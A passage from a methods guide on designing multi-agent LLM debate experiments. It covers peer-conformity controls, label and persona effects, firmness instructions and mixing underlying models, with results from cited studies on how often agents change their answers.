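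Arguments seem to matter on questions with a correct answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested agents on logic puzzles and found that those in the minority more readily kept a correct answer than corrected a wrong one. Valid reasoning also made corrections more likely. But better arguments didn't always have more influence. When a stronger model supplied high-quality reasoning, its teammates corrected their mistakes less often than when a weaker model did (80% compared with 93%). The paper suggests that weaker models can't always judge the quality of an argument.

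Swapping the sides tests whether the minority lost only because it was outnumbered. If so, the lone liberty agent and the lone safety agent would survive equally often. A gap between them could come from either the default or the arguments, since either could give safety the advantage. Adding an issue where the default favours liberty, such as river swimming, can rule out a general advantage for safety, but the best arguments on that issue might also happen to favour liberty.

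Fine-tuning is a stronger test because the issue stays the same. After Taubenfeld and colleagues trained Mistral on Republican answers, the agents rated climate change as less serious. The evidence about climate change was the same as before, so the merits of the case can't explain the shift. Their same-party debates support the same conclusion, since the Republican agents moved toward the default with no Democrat in the conversation. De Marzo and colleagues' agents exchanged no arguments, but their models' biases still affected the outcome.

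Fine-tuning doesn't rule out every explanation that involves arguments. A model trained on Republican answers may write better Republican speeches, and it may also find such speeches more convincing. Either effect could shift the debate, and we can't tell from the agents' ratings which did.

A designer can separate how a model writes arguments from how it responds to them by giving both models the same text. People, or a model that takes no other part in the experiment, write equally long arguments for each side of the helmet question. The original model and the fine-tuned one then read these arguments, with the same personas and the same number of peers on each side. If the liberty agent gives way more often on one model than on the other, the difference comes from how the model reads and responds, since neither model wrote the arguments.

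## Separating peer influence from other causes of change

Swapping the sides shows how much a lone agent gains or loses from its model's default position, but not how much of the change came from the other agents. A liberty agent that ends up supporting compulsory helmets might have done the same if the designer had simply asked it again.

To find out, the designer saves the liberty agent's first answer and continues from it in three separate conversations:

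- No peers: the agent sees its own earlier answer and answers again.
- Positions only: the agent also sees that four other agents answered yes.
- Positions with reasons: the agent also reads their arguments.

The persona prompt, panel instructions and closing request stay the same in all three conditions. Changes in the condition without peers come from drift or chance. Additional changes when the agent sees only its peers' positions suggest a response to being outnumbered, and further changes when it also sees their reasons suggest that the arguments mattered too. A designer can restart a language model from the same point as often as necessary, so earlier conditions don't affect later ones, as they would with a person.

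The no-peer conversation should have as many rounds as the discussion, because a persona may fade even when nobody argues with it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral et al., 2026) matches the number of rounds by sending each agent the same messages as in the debate, but without the other agents' responses. A third of its 2,400 questions concern values and moral judgment, so the control covers more than factual questions.

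Agents in a discussion also read far more text than agents answering alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) controls for this by adding a condition in which agents read their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. For example, the liberty agent could read four posts by other agents about library opening hours. If it then abandons its position as often as it does after reading their posts about helmets, the other agents' views on helmets probably aren't the cause.

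### How often agents change their answers alone

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran all three conditions with five GPT-4o agents. The agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Eight of those lacked later data, leaving 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs. In the next round, each agent received its earlier answer and a request to reconsider, with or without the other agents' answers and reasoning.

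With no peer information, agents changed their answers in 36.98% of the pairs, compared with 46.85% when they saw only their peers' positions and 50.56% when they also saw reasons. A researcher who ran only the full discussion might have attributed all of the changes to it.

Hao and colleagues then examined the 3,277 pairs in which the agent had kept its answer when asked alone. In 29.30% of these, the agent switched to a peer's answer when it saw the positions, which they call strict conformity.

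The same design can be used to study values, but the rates may differ because these questions are factual. More than a third of the changes that agents made without peers corrected a wrong answer, and the helmet question has no correct answer. The sample also contains only questions on which five identical agents had disagreed, so the model was probably unsure of the answers. In a minority-value experiment, the persona prompts create the disagreement, so the agents may change their answers less often.

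Even on factual questions, the no-peer rate depends heavily on the model. On MMLU-Pro it was 11.91% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.07% for Qwen3-Plus, so a designer can't reuse a rate from another study. The rate also depends on the wording of the request. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. If the discussion prompt uses "reconsider" and the no-peer prompt uses "answer again", part of the apparent peer influence will come from the difference in wording.

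Experimenters can keep the wording constant by using the debate prompt in both conditions. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) did this and showed agents either everyone's previous responses or only their own. Agents that saw only their own were less accurate in all twelve multiple-choice settings, by 1.44 to 4.81 percentage points. Hao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a majority vote was right on 77.35% of questions whether agents had reconsidered alone or read their peers' reasoning. Seeing peers' responses therefore seems to help more than reconsidering alone in some set-ups but not in others, so designers should run this control in their own set-up.

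### Why the difference isn't a count of persuaded agents

Suppose that 50% of liberty agents abandon their value in discussion and 35% do so when asked again alone. The subtraction gives

50% − 35% = 15 percentage points.

It is tempting to say that the discussion persuaded 15 agents in every 100. But the 35 that change alone may not be among the 50 that change in discussion. Reading opposing views could steady some agents, perhaps by reminding them what they are arguing against. Here are two of the ways in which 100 agents could produce the same two percentages:

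| What the agent does | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in both conditions | 35 | 15 |
| Changes only in discussion | 15 | 35 |
| Changes only when alone | 0 | 20 |
| Changes in neither | 50 | 30 |

In case A, the discussion makes 15 agents change and stops none from changing. In case B, it makes 35 change and stops 20, so the difference is still 15. The number of agents that change only in discussion could be anywhere from 15 to 50. The 15-point difference is a net effect, so it measures how discussion alters the survival rate, but it doesn't measure how many agents were influenced.

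The net increase in changed answers can be much smaller than the number of answers that change only when agents see peers' positions. In Hao and colleagues' data, seeing positions raised the rate of change by 9.87 points, or 513 pairs. That is the difference between the 1,094 pairs in which the agent changed only when it saw positions and the 581 in which it changed only when it saw none. For Qwen3-Plus, the difference is negative, because agents changed 74.07% of their answers alone and 47.83% after seeing positions. Yet about 39% of the Qwen3-Plus pairs that were stable alone switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw positions.

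The strict-conformity rate avoids this problem by looking only at stable agents, but it can count random changes as conformity. Suppose that every liberty agent has a 35% chance of changing its answer each time it is asked, whatever it reads. Of the agents that keep their answer when alone, 35% will then change in the discussion by chance. On a yes-or-no issue, any agent that abandons "no" switches to the majority's "yes", so the strict-conformity rate would be 35% even with no peer influence. Multiple-choice questions reduce this error, since a random change may land on an answer that no peer gave.

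Hao and colleagues list their single no-peer call as a limitation. Researchers can run the no-peer condition twice and count the agents that keep their answer in one run but change it in the other. This shows how much apparent conformity arises by chance, and the rate of conformity in the discussion must exceed that level to be evidence of peer influence.

Estimating the difference precisely also requires enough agents. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points with 100 separate liberty agents in each condition, and about 3.5 points with 400.

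### Numbers and arguments

Comparing agents that see only their peers' positions with agents that also see their peers' reasons can help separate the effect of how many peers hold a position from the effect of their arguments. In practice, the experiment also needs to vary something within each condition.

For numbers, the designer can vary how many of the four peers say yes. Among Hao and colleagues' agents that began with a correct answer and kept it when alone, 68% switched to a peer's wrong answer if no peer agreed with them, compared with 6% if three did. Those agents faced different questions, though, and an agent may be more likely to stand alone on a hard one. So Hao and colleagues also fixed the starting point. They took 250 questions that an agent had answered wrongly and changed only the answers it saw from its peers:

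| Peers giving the correct answer | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

One correct peer made little difference against three that agreed on a wrong answer. Running the same series on the helmet question provides the variation in opposing peers required to separate conformity from the persona with the log-odds formula. None of the effect on that question can come from the agent recognising a correct answer.

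The effect of an argument is hard to isolate because text can persuade an agent simply by looking like reasoning. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues had a single peer give a wrong answer in four ways. The table shows how often the agent adopted it. They chose cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to yield to the peer, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

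| What the peer's message contained | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that the answer was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General remarks that didn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

General remarks, such as that the option "fits the overall context of the question", made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer than a bare claim did, but made DeepSeek less likely to adopt it. An argument about the question itself had more effect than general remarks on all three models, although it was also longer. A designer who wants to attribute a change to the safety agents' arguments should therefore add a condition in which those agents give empty reasons of similar length.

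Researchers can also have one agent present all the arguments for helmets while the other three say nothing. If the liberty agent gives in as often to one speaker as to four, the arguments are a better explanation than the number of opponents.

An agent's own account of why it changed its answer is weak evidence of the cause. Batra and colleagues stopped agents after they had read their peers' messages but before they had written any reasoning, and forced them to answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the eventual one in 65.4% of cases where the answer changed in debate, compared with 22.3% where it changed without peers. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B (52.4% and 35.4%). These figures pool value questions with factual and safety questions, but they suggest that an agent often switches its answer before it writes its reasons.

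The arguments the agent read may still have influenced it. When Batra and colleagues separated the reasoning in peers' messages from the bare answers, the reasoning influenced agents more.

### Private answers before and after

An agent may agree during a discussion but still disagree when it answers privately. Social psychologists call this public compliance and distinguish it from private acceptance, which is a real change of mind. *Silent Dissent* warns that a simple count of converted agents mixes the two. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models tended to conform more when agents voted in public, which suggests that public answers alone can overstate how many agents have changed position.

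Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, asked agents for private answers before and after a discussion. Groups of five GPT-3.5-Turbo agents represented different countries and discussed questions from international opinion surveys. The researchers first removed agents whose answers didn't fit the survey results for their country. They then looked for three kinds of inconsistency:

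- Conformity: in the discussion, the agent voices an opinion in line with other agents that differs from its private answers both before and after.
- Confabulation: the agent's final private answer matches neither its first answer nor anything said in the discussion. This happened with 15.59% of final answers after debates and 8.85% after collaborative discussions.
- Impersonation: the agent speaks as a different nationality from the one assigned to it. This happened in 3.12% of debate messages and 0.26% of collaborative ones.

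Among agents whose private answer was the same before and after a debate, the rate of voicing a different opinion during it varied with how the group was divided. It averaged 43% for lone dissenters and 64% for the two agents who each held a separate view when the other three agreed. But the same table lists 71% for groups that started unanimous. If that figure is right, this measure of conformity reflects a good deal besides pressure from opponents.

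Private answers also changed often on both sides. In the four-to-one debates, 53% of lone dissenters ended with a different private answer, as did 46% of the agents in the majority. In unanimous groups, 29% of agents did. A researcher who tracked only the dissenters might have attributed their changes to pressure from the majority, when most of the instability was common to both sides. Baltaji and colleagues did not test how often agents change their answers when asked again without a discussion. Hao and colleagues cite this design and add that control.

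A yes-or-no label doesn't reveal confabulation, just as it didn't reveal the partial change of mind in the passport case. A free-text private answer will show whether a liberty agent has invented a third position, such as making helmets compulsory only on fast roads.

Later work has found the opposite of public compliance, with agents giving an answer privately more often than they endorse it publicly. In Huang, Zou and colleagues' *Believed but Not Said* (2026), ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents for a private answer. With three agents asserting the false answer, the others gave it privately in 51.6% of the turns in which they could have seen it, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Most of their other public responses ignored the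 claim or hedged.

When a single agent pushed the false answer, 44.8% of the others gave it at the end, compared with 0.6% of agents in groups where nobody pushed it, so chance can't explain the result. The experiment used factual questions chosen so that models rarely give the false answer by themselves, which makes them very different from the helmet question, where "yes" is already the default. Still, it shows that agents can change their views privately without changing their public position, much as they can agree publicly while still disagreeing in private.

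For the helmet case, the designer should record each agent's public and private answers after every round. A liberty agent that says yes publicly and no privately has gone along with the group. One that says no publicly and yes privately has kept arguing for a position it would no longer choose. The public answer determines whether the minority value survives in the group's output, but only the private answer shows whether the agent still holds it.

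The designer needs to define carefully what counts as a private answer from a language model. The agent remembers only the text in its context, so if the designer asks in a fresh conversation with only the persona prompt, the agent will usually return to its first answer. Huang and colleagues keep the recent discussion in the agent's context and hide only its own answer from the other agents. The designer should also keep each private answer out of the agent's later context, as with the persona check.

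### Labels for the agent's own answer and its peers

Debate prompts usually tell an agent which answer is its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (*When Identity Skews Debate*, 2025) tested whether that label matters. They paired each agent with one peer and looked at cases where the two had disagreed. The standard prompt introduced one response as the agent's most recent opinion and the other as another agent's. The anonymised prompt listed both as opinions from agents, in random order.

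With the labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements over medical questions and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without the labels, it switched in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%, a gap of 2.4 points. The labels made agents favor the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, and their own answer in the other two.

In one example, a Llama agent correctly diagnosed an infant's diarrhoea as a temporary lactase deficiency. In the next round it reached the same diagnosis by the same reasoning, but then noted the other agent's opinion and chose fructose intolerance. With the labels removed, it kept the correct diagnosis.

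Choi and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model. The agent has a score α for each answer, and each response it reads adds a weight w to the answer it supports. The agent picks an answer with probability proportional to the total. Then

P(follow peer) − P(keep own) = [(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total,

where "total" is the sum of all the scores after the update. The first bracket reflects what the agent already thought of the two answers, and the second reflects only the labels. Suppose both answers start with a score of 2, and the agent gives its peer's response a weight of 3 and its own a weight of 1. It follows the peer with probability 5/8 and keeps its own answer with probability 3/8. If the weights are equal, each probability is one half.

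Two copies with the same prompt have no systematic reason to favour either answer, so the gap should be about zero without labels. But the liberty agent's persona should raise its score for "no", so it should still favour that answer when it can't tell which response it wrote. The designer can run the helmet discussion with and without labels and treat the difference in survival as the effect of the labels. Choi and colleagues also found such an effect in groups with different personas, but it was smaller, falling from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen2.5-32B.

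The anonymised version still shows the liberty agent four yes answers and one no, so it doesn't remove the pressure to agree with the majority. It also differs from deleting the agent's earlier no, which would leave only the four yes answers.

Labels that identify the other agents' personas have a separate effect. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, gave pairs of agents gender or racial personas and prepared their opening statements in advance, so that the same words could come from any persona. One agent tried to change the other's stance on a political, ethical or social claim. Agents conformed more to others with the same persona:

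| Model | Racial personas: all pairs | Racial personas: same persona | Gender personas: all pairs | Gender personas: same persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 69.8% | 68.1% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.7% | 46.0% | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.9% | 79.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% |

The same tendency appeared on science questions, except that Gemini agents with racial personas conformed slightly less when they shared a persona (58.0%) than when they did not (60.5%). The overall rates also depend on whether agents had to justify their stance. Gemini and DeepSeek agents seldom changed their stance in the first round if they had to give reasons, so Li and colleagues let them state it without any, which made them much easier to persuade.

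This effect is much stronger in people. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites an experiment by Abrams and colleagues in which 32% of responses followed an obviously wrong group answer when no group identity was involved. The figure was 58% when the answer came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from an opposing group.

If liberty and safety labels work the same way, they could make the helmet minority look more robust than it is. The liberty agent would discount the four opponents because they belong to another group, while the four would reinforce one another. Li and colleagues tested demographic personas, so this is a guess for value personas.

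A hidden-persona control can test whether an agent changes its position because it knows the other agents' personas. Each agent keeps its own persona prompt, but the designer removes the other agents' names, roles and values from the messages. Another version keeps the messages but swaps the labels, so that an agent told to value liberty reads arguments for safety as coming from other supporters of liberty. Li and colleagues always told each agent the other's persona, so their results can't show what happens when it is hidden. They also included pairs without personas, which are a useful baseline.

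The designer should also hide personas before anyone speaks. Baltaji and colleagues found that the agent opening a discussion often changed its stated opinion after seeing only the other participants' nationalities. The designer should remove claims about competence too, since Batra and colleagues found that a peer's stated track record affected answers in all three models, more than its professional status did.

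### Varying how firmly agents hold their views

A minority view can also persist because the agents' prompts tell them to hold on to it, as the stubborn personas in the DelibTrace study showed. The designer can test for this by writing instructions at two or three levels of firmness, from "revise your view freely" to "keep your view unless you find a specific error in it", and giving majority and minority agents the same instruction in each run.

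Here are some invented survival rates for the lone liberty agent:

| | Majority may revise freely | Majority must hold firm |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty agent may revise freely | 25% | 20% |
| Liberty agent must hold firm | 85% | 80% |

A study that gave a firm instruction only to the liberty agent would find 85% survival. When both sides have the same instruction, survival is 25% or 80%, depending on which instruction the designer chose. Neither figure is the true rate for minorities, so a report should give the wording of the instructions and the results at each level of firmness.

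Repeating the table's conditions with a lone safety agent shows whether telling agents to hold firm hides the model's default. Suppose 65% of safety agents keep their value when everyone may revise freely, and 85% do when everyone must hold firm. The gap between the two values is then 40 points under the first prompt and 5 under the second. A designer who used only the firm prompt might conclude that the model's default hardly matters.

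In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, only the objectors had the goal of fitting in, and their conformity rate stayed between 55% and 65% as the groups grew from 10 to 40 agents. The steady rate is consistent with that goal causing most of the conformity, but the constant ratio of objectors to supporters could also explain it. Giving both sides the goal, and then neither, would help distinguish these explanations.

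Firm instructions may also have unintended effects. Baltaji and colleagues told agents in debates to stand firm in their beliefs, yet those agents confabulated and impersonated other nationalities more often than agents in collaborative discussions. The two conditions also differed in other ways, so the instruction may not be the cause. Still, a designer can't assume that a firmer prompt produces a more consistent persona.

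Telling agents not to conform can make them less responsive to good reasons as well as to social pressure. Hao and colleagues told agents not to change their answer just because others had chosen differently, and to switch only if they could identify a concrete reason. They applied this instruction to the fifth of cases in which agents seemed most likely to follow a peer. It reduced switches from right to wrong by 1.4 percentage points and switches from wrong to right by about 2.1. Accuracy did not detectably improve.

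Value questions have no right answer that would show whether an agent told to hold firm is ignoring good reasons, so the designer has to build a test for this. One option is to add a fact that should satisfy anyone who objects to helmet laws on liberty grounds, for example that any adult can opt out by ticking a box. A liberty agent that weighs reasons should then drop its objection, or at least explain why the opt-out isn't enough. If it repeats its original objection word for word, the objection probably survived the main experiment because the agent was told to hold firm.

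## Running the experiment with different underlying models

If every agent runs on the same model, the results may hold only for that model, even if the designer swaps the sides, adds a no-peer control and varies the instructions. Giving the agents different models means that a single model's default position no longer influences all of them. But models also differ in how well they argue, how much they write and how readily they give way. If the liberty agent runs on one model and the safety agents on another, any of these differences could determine which value survives.

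### One model compared with seven

Sela ran the policy debates described earlier both on a single model and on a mixture of models. Each debate had three debaters and seven evaluators and lasted three rounds. The evaluators' assigned values included security and simplicity.

The options in the child welfare scenario were intensive support for families, placement outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. The options in the housing scenario were rent control, looser zoning rules, and public housing paid for by new taxes. For each scenario, all ten agents ran on Mistral-7B in 25 runs. In another 35 runs, each evaluator ran on a different small model.

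Sela measures agreement with first-choice concentration:

concentration = (v − N/K) / (N − N/K),

where v is the number of first-choice votes for the most popular option, N is the number of evaluators (7) and K is the number of options (3). The printed formula rounds N/K down to 2, but the reported values fit only the unrounded 7/3. A 3–2–2 split then scores 14.3%, and each further vote for the leading option adds 21.4 points, up to 100% for a unanimous group. The same formula converts the reported averages back into votes:

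| Scenario | Models | Concentration | Average votes for the leading option | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Mistral-7B only | 70.9% | 5.6 of 7 | Intensive support 25 |
| Child welfare | Seven models | 46.1% | 4.5 of 7 | Intensive support 32, placement 1, standard practice 1, tie 1 |
| Housing | Mistral-7B only | 46.0% | 4.5 of 7 | Public housing 23, zoning 1, tie 1 |
| Housing | Seven models | 22.9% | 3.4 of 7 | Rent control 15, public housing 12, zoning 3, ties 5 |

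Mixing the models took about one vote away from the leading option in both scenarios. Intensive support still won 32 of 35 child welfare runs, but the result changed in most housing runs, and rent control, which had never won with Mistral-7B alone, became the most frequent winner.

Low concentration doesn't show that the evaluators followed their values. Seven evaluators choosing at random among three options would average 28.8% concentration, and the mixed housing groups divided their votes even more evenly. The votes weren't random, because the evaluator with a given value usually made the same choice. The pragmatism evaluator, for example, chose public housing in 91% of the mixed runs. But almost every value was paired with a different model, so the models, the values or both could explain the pattern.

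### What else changed with the models

Mixing models could lower concentration without preserving any values. Suppose, as an extreme case, that seven models ignore their value prompts. Three always choose rent control, two always choose public housing and two always choose looser zoning. Every single-model group would be unanimous and score 100%. A group with one of each model would score 14.3%, the lowest possible, although no evaluator's value had affected its vote. Okawa's mixed groups have the same problem.

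Sela's results contain some evidence of this. Three of the seven evaluators had the same value, security, but ran on different models. In the child welfare runs, the Gemma2-9B evaluator consistently voted for established methods, while the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B evaluator often argued about performance instead. Some of the added disagreement therefore came from the models rather than the values. The three evaluators also had different names and trait settings, so the models may not explain all of the difference.

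The single-model runs are a weak baseline because they used only Mistral-7B. The pragmatism evaluator ran on that model in both conditions, and in the mixed runs it still chose the option that had won the single-model runs, 94% of the time for child welfare and 91% for housing. Mistral-7B may tend to choose those options whatever its prompt says, in which case the single-model groups mostly reflected its default. Alternatively, pragmatism may favour them. Running the pragmatism evaluator on a second model would help distinguish these explanations.

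A stronger baseline would include a single-model group for each of the seven models. If some of those groups were as divided as the mixed group, the drop in concentration would come from replacing Mistral-7B rather than from mixing models. DelibTrace's mixed groups have the same confound.

In the mixed housing runs, the debater for rent control also ran on Qwen3-8B instead of Mistral-7B, while the debater for public housing stayed on Mistral-7B. Rent control may have gained votes because its debater argued better. A designer can rule this out by saving the debates and showing the same texts to both kinds of evaluator group.

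Sela also rewrote the child welfare options to make them equally attractive, and concentration in the mixed groups barely changed, at 48.6%. Sela concludes that the debate causes the remaining agreement. But the models may also share a preference for intensive support that rewording didn't remove. Asking the evaluators to rank the options without reading any debate would test this.

Most importantly, the evaluators ranked the options separately, so the experiment didn't test whether an evaluator with an unpopular judgment would keep it in a group with six others who disagreed.

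### Whether the evaluators reasoned from their values

Sela then checked whether each evaluator's reasoning fitted its assigned value. Claude Sonnet 4 read the value's name and definition and the evaluator's reasoning, but not the evaluator's ranking, and gave a coherence score from 0 to 1. Sela multiplied each evaluator's ranking points by this score.

The weighting lowered concentration from 46.1% to 40.8% in the child welfare scenario, because the pragmatism and simplicity evaluators scored low and usually sided with the majority. It raised concentration from 22.9% to 26.6% in the housing scenario, because the two highest-scoring values, performance and risk tolerance, both tended to favour looser zoning. Sela doesn't specify how the weights enter the concentration formula, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

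Filtering out agents that fail a coherence check can therefore make a group look more or less divided, depending on which models reason well. Sela recommends reporting the results with and without the weights. The scores were fairly stable. A second scoring by the same model came within 0.2 of the first in 86% of cases, and GPT-5.2 ranked the evaluators similarly. However, an evaluator can score well simply because its preferred option is easy to defend in terms of its assigned value. For example, a security evaluator that supports a proven family programme will naturally write about stability.

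Choosing models by vocabulary didn't work well either. Sela had assigned models to roles partly by counting words typical of each value in their answers to test prompts. Of the pairings chosen, Mistral-7B and pragmatism were the closest match, but Mistral-7B produced some of the least coherent reasoning in the experiment itself.

Sela scored only the mixed groups, so we don't know whether mixing improved or harmed the evaluators' reasoning. If the single-model evaluators were more faithful to their values, some of the extra disagreement in the mixed groups could come from lower fidelity.

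Sela calculated a "trustworthy tension rate" from the same scores, using six pairs of values that ought to conflict, such as security and risk tolerance. A pair counts as trustworthy if both evaluators reason coherently from their values, whether or not they agree. The rate was 55.2% for child welfare and 44.8% for housing. Coherent disagreement accounted for only 34.3 percentage points of the rate in each scenario, and coherent agreement accounted for the rest. Three of the six pairs involved creativity, which had no evaluator of its own because of a tie in the software's settings, so Sela used the risk-tolerance evaluator instead.

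### Small models that hold or give way entirely

Before settling on this check, Sela tried three designs that asked evaluators to reconsider, and all three failed. When evaluators read summaries of everyone else's critiques, they switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, often one that none of them had originally supported. When they read only a critique from an evaluator with a conflicting value, even one relevant counter-argument could change their vote. When they reread their own reasoning and checked it against their value, no vote changed in ten test runs.

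Sela concludes that models of about 8 billion parameters either keep their position or abandon it completely. If so, a minority agent running on such a model cannot consider an objection and then reject it. The first two designs are closer to a minority-value experiment than the main study is, because the evaluators encountered opposing views from their peers, but Sela gives no switching rates for either design.

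The measure may also exaggerate the pattern, because a ranking of three options can't show when an evaluator keeps its first choice but with less conviction. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured such partial changes in newer models by reading the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. On a seven-point scale, Qwen3.8-27B's agreement with its own earlier statement was 6.74 after neutral filler text and 5.81 after it and its peer had both expressed disagreement, but its probability of choosing the same answer barely changed. A designer can detect this kind of softening by asking the liberty agent for a rating as well as a yes or no.

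### How readily different models give way

Even without assigned values, models differ greatly in how often they change their answers. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) paired GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,000 moral disputes from Reddit, chosen because commenters had disagreed about them. Each model picked one of five verdicts on who was to blame. If the two disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds.

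They report how often each model changed its verdict as a share of all 1,000 disputes. Since the discussion stopped if the models agreed at once, dividing by the share of disputes with an initial disagreement gives a clearer comparison:

| Pair | Initial disagreement | Changed verdict after disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 33.9% | GPT-4.1 9%, Claude 83% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 46.4% | GPT-4.1 1%, Gemini 89% |
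| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | Claude 73%, Gemini 71% |

If these rates carried over to the helmet case, a liberty agent on GPT-4.1 would almost always keep its position and a liberty agent on Gemini would almost always lose it. An experimenter who gave liberty to GPT-4.1 and safety to Gemini could easily attribute this difference between the models to the strength of liberty as a value.

But GPT-4.1 resisted changing its verdict only when both models answered at the same time. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had the models answer in turn, so that the second model saw the first one's verdict from that round. Nearly 90% of discussions ended in agreement in the first round when Claude answered first, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did.

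To combine the results, they fitted a model in which the log-odds of a verdict depend on the model's usual preferences, the dispute, whether the model gave that verdict in the previous round, and how many times other models had given it. The table shows how much each of the last two factors multiplies the odds of a verdict:

| Model | It gave this verdict in the previous round | Each time a peer gave it earlier in this round | Each time a peer gave it in previous rounds |
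|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 8.68 | 1.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 5.21 | 1.01 |

GPT-4.1 had the strongest tendency both to repeat its own verdict and to copy one it had just seen. *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, a workshop abstract of the same study, describes GPT as two to three times more resistant to change than the others, which fits the repetition but not the copying. Because a model may copy the verdicts it sees, a designer should rotate the speaking order along with the models, or collect answers simultaneously.

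The prompt also affected how often models changed their verdicts. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to give more weight to reaching consensus, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict about five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini, though still less often than Claude and Gemini did.

GPT-4.1 also started from different judgments. In its first answers, it cleared the person who posted the story in 79% to 85% of disputes, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, and it appealed more often to personal autonomy. A liberty agent running on GPT-4.1 might therefore benefit from the model's default judgments as well as its tendency to keep its position. The study didn't assign the models values, so it can't show whether GPT-4.1 would defend a persona's position as firmly as its own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, and they describe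 the three models as already outdated.

Newer models seem to change their answers much less. Qian had groups of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions, again without personas. Some groups used only GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three models from the GPT-5.6 family, and some combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, from other developers. Qian also told the models to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each turn.

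In two-member debates with hostile instructions, 12.0% of replies leaned toward disagreement in single-model groups, compared with 43.7% in groups that mixed models from different developers. But in every kind of group, members ended with their initial answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. A researcher who measured only expressed disagreement would conclude that mixing models protects dissent, even though members' answers were about as stable in single-model groups.

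Members often agreed from the start, so many faced little opposition. Qian therefore also privately instructed one member to argue against its partner. The partner changed its answer in 7.7% of those cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. If persona agents on these models are equally stable, most minorities will keep their values in any mixture, and the experiment will need a large sample to detect an effect of mixing.

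### Personas that work on one model and fail on another

A persona prompt that produces a clear minority on one model may produce none on another. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) staged debates among a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent on abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration. They ran the debates on five models and used Mistral 7B to rate each statement's agreement with a policy position from 1 to 7.

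On DeepSeek-R1, the three agents' scores clustered tightly in all the debates. A researcher who treated its Republican as a minority agent would be studying a group with little disagreement for debate to reduce. DeepSeek-R1 had also scored lowest at playing a Republican when Bandaru and colleagues asked the agents 21 political questions before the debates. On Gemma 7B, the neutral agent often took a side and was sometimes more extreme than the partisans.

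*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) reports a similar failure in a study where agents with opposing personas debated a constitution. Two of the six model families couldn't sustain the adversarial persona. The persona failed from the start rather than under pressure from the other agents, so a check before the discussion would have detected the problem.

In mixed groups, agents might also favour others running on their own model. Bandaru and colleagues gave the neutral agent the Democrat's model in some debates and the Republican's in others. The neutral agent didn't move toward the partisan that shared its model. They conclude that agents don't recognise or respond to a shared model, but they illustrate this with charts of individual debates, which are weaker evidence than a statistical comparison.

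*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) found larger differences in how agents treated one another depending on their models. In its simulated social network, agents ran on five different models. Agents on all five, including gpt-oss-20b itself, commented on posts by gpt-oss-20b agents more than chance would predict, but agents on Magistral-Small commented on one another's posts less than chance would predict. The agents were therefore mostly attracted to a particular style of writing rather than to their own model.

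Removing names from messages won't hide these styles. A simple text classifier identified with 92% accuracy which of the five models had written a post. If the liberty agent runs on a model whose style other agents favor, its arguments may receive more attention than the same arguments from another model.

### Rotating the models across the values

The remedy is a crossed design, in which every model is assigned every value, in both the minority and the majority. Sela mentions testing each model on all the values as future work. Roytburg and Ippolito have already rotated models among personas by dividing the personas into blocks, giving each block a model, and repeating the simulation with the models moved to different blocks. The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when it ran on Magistral-Small.

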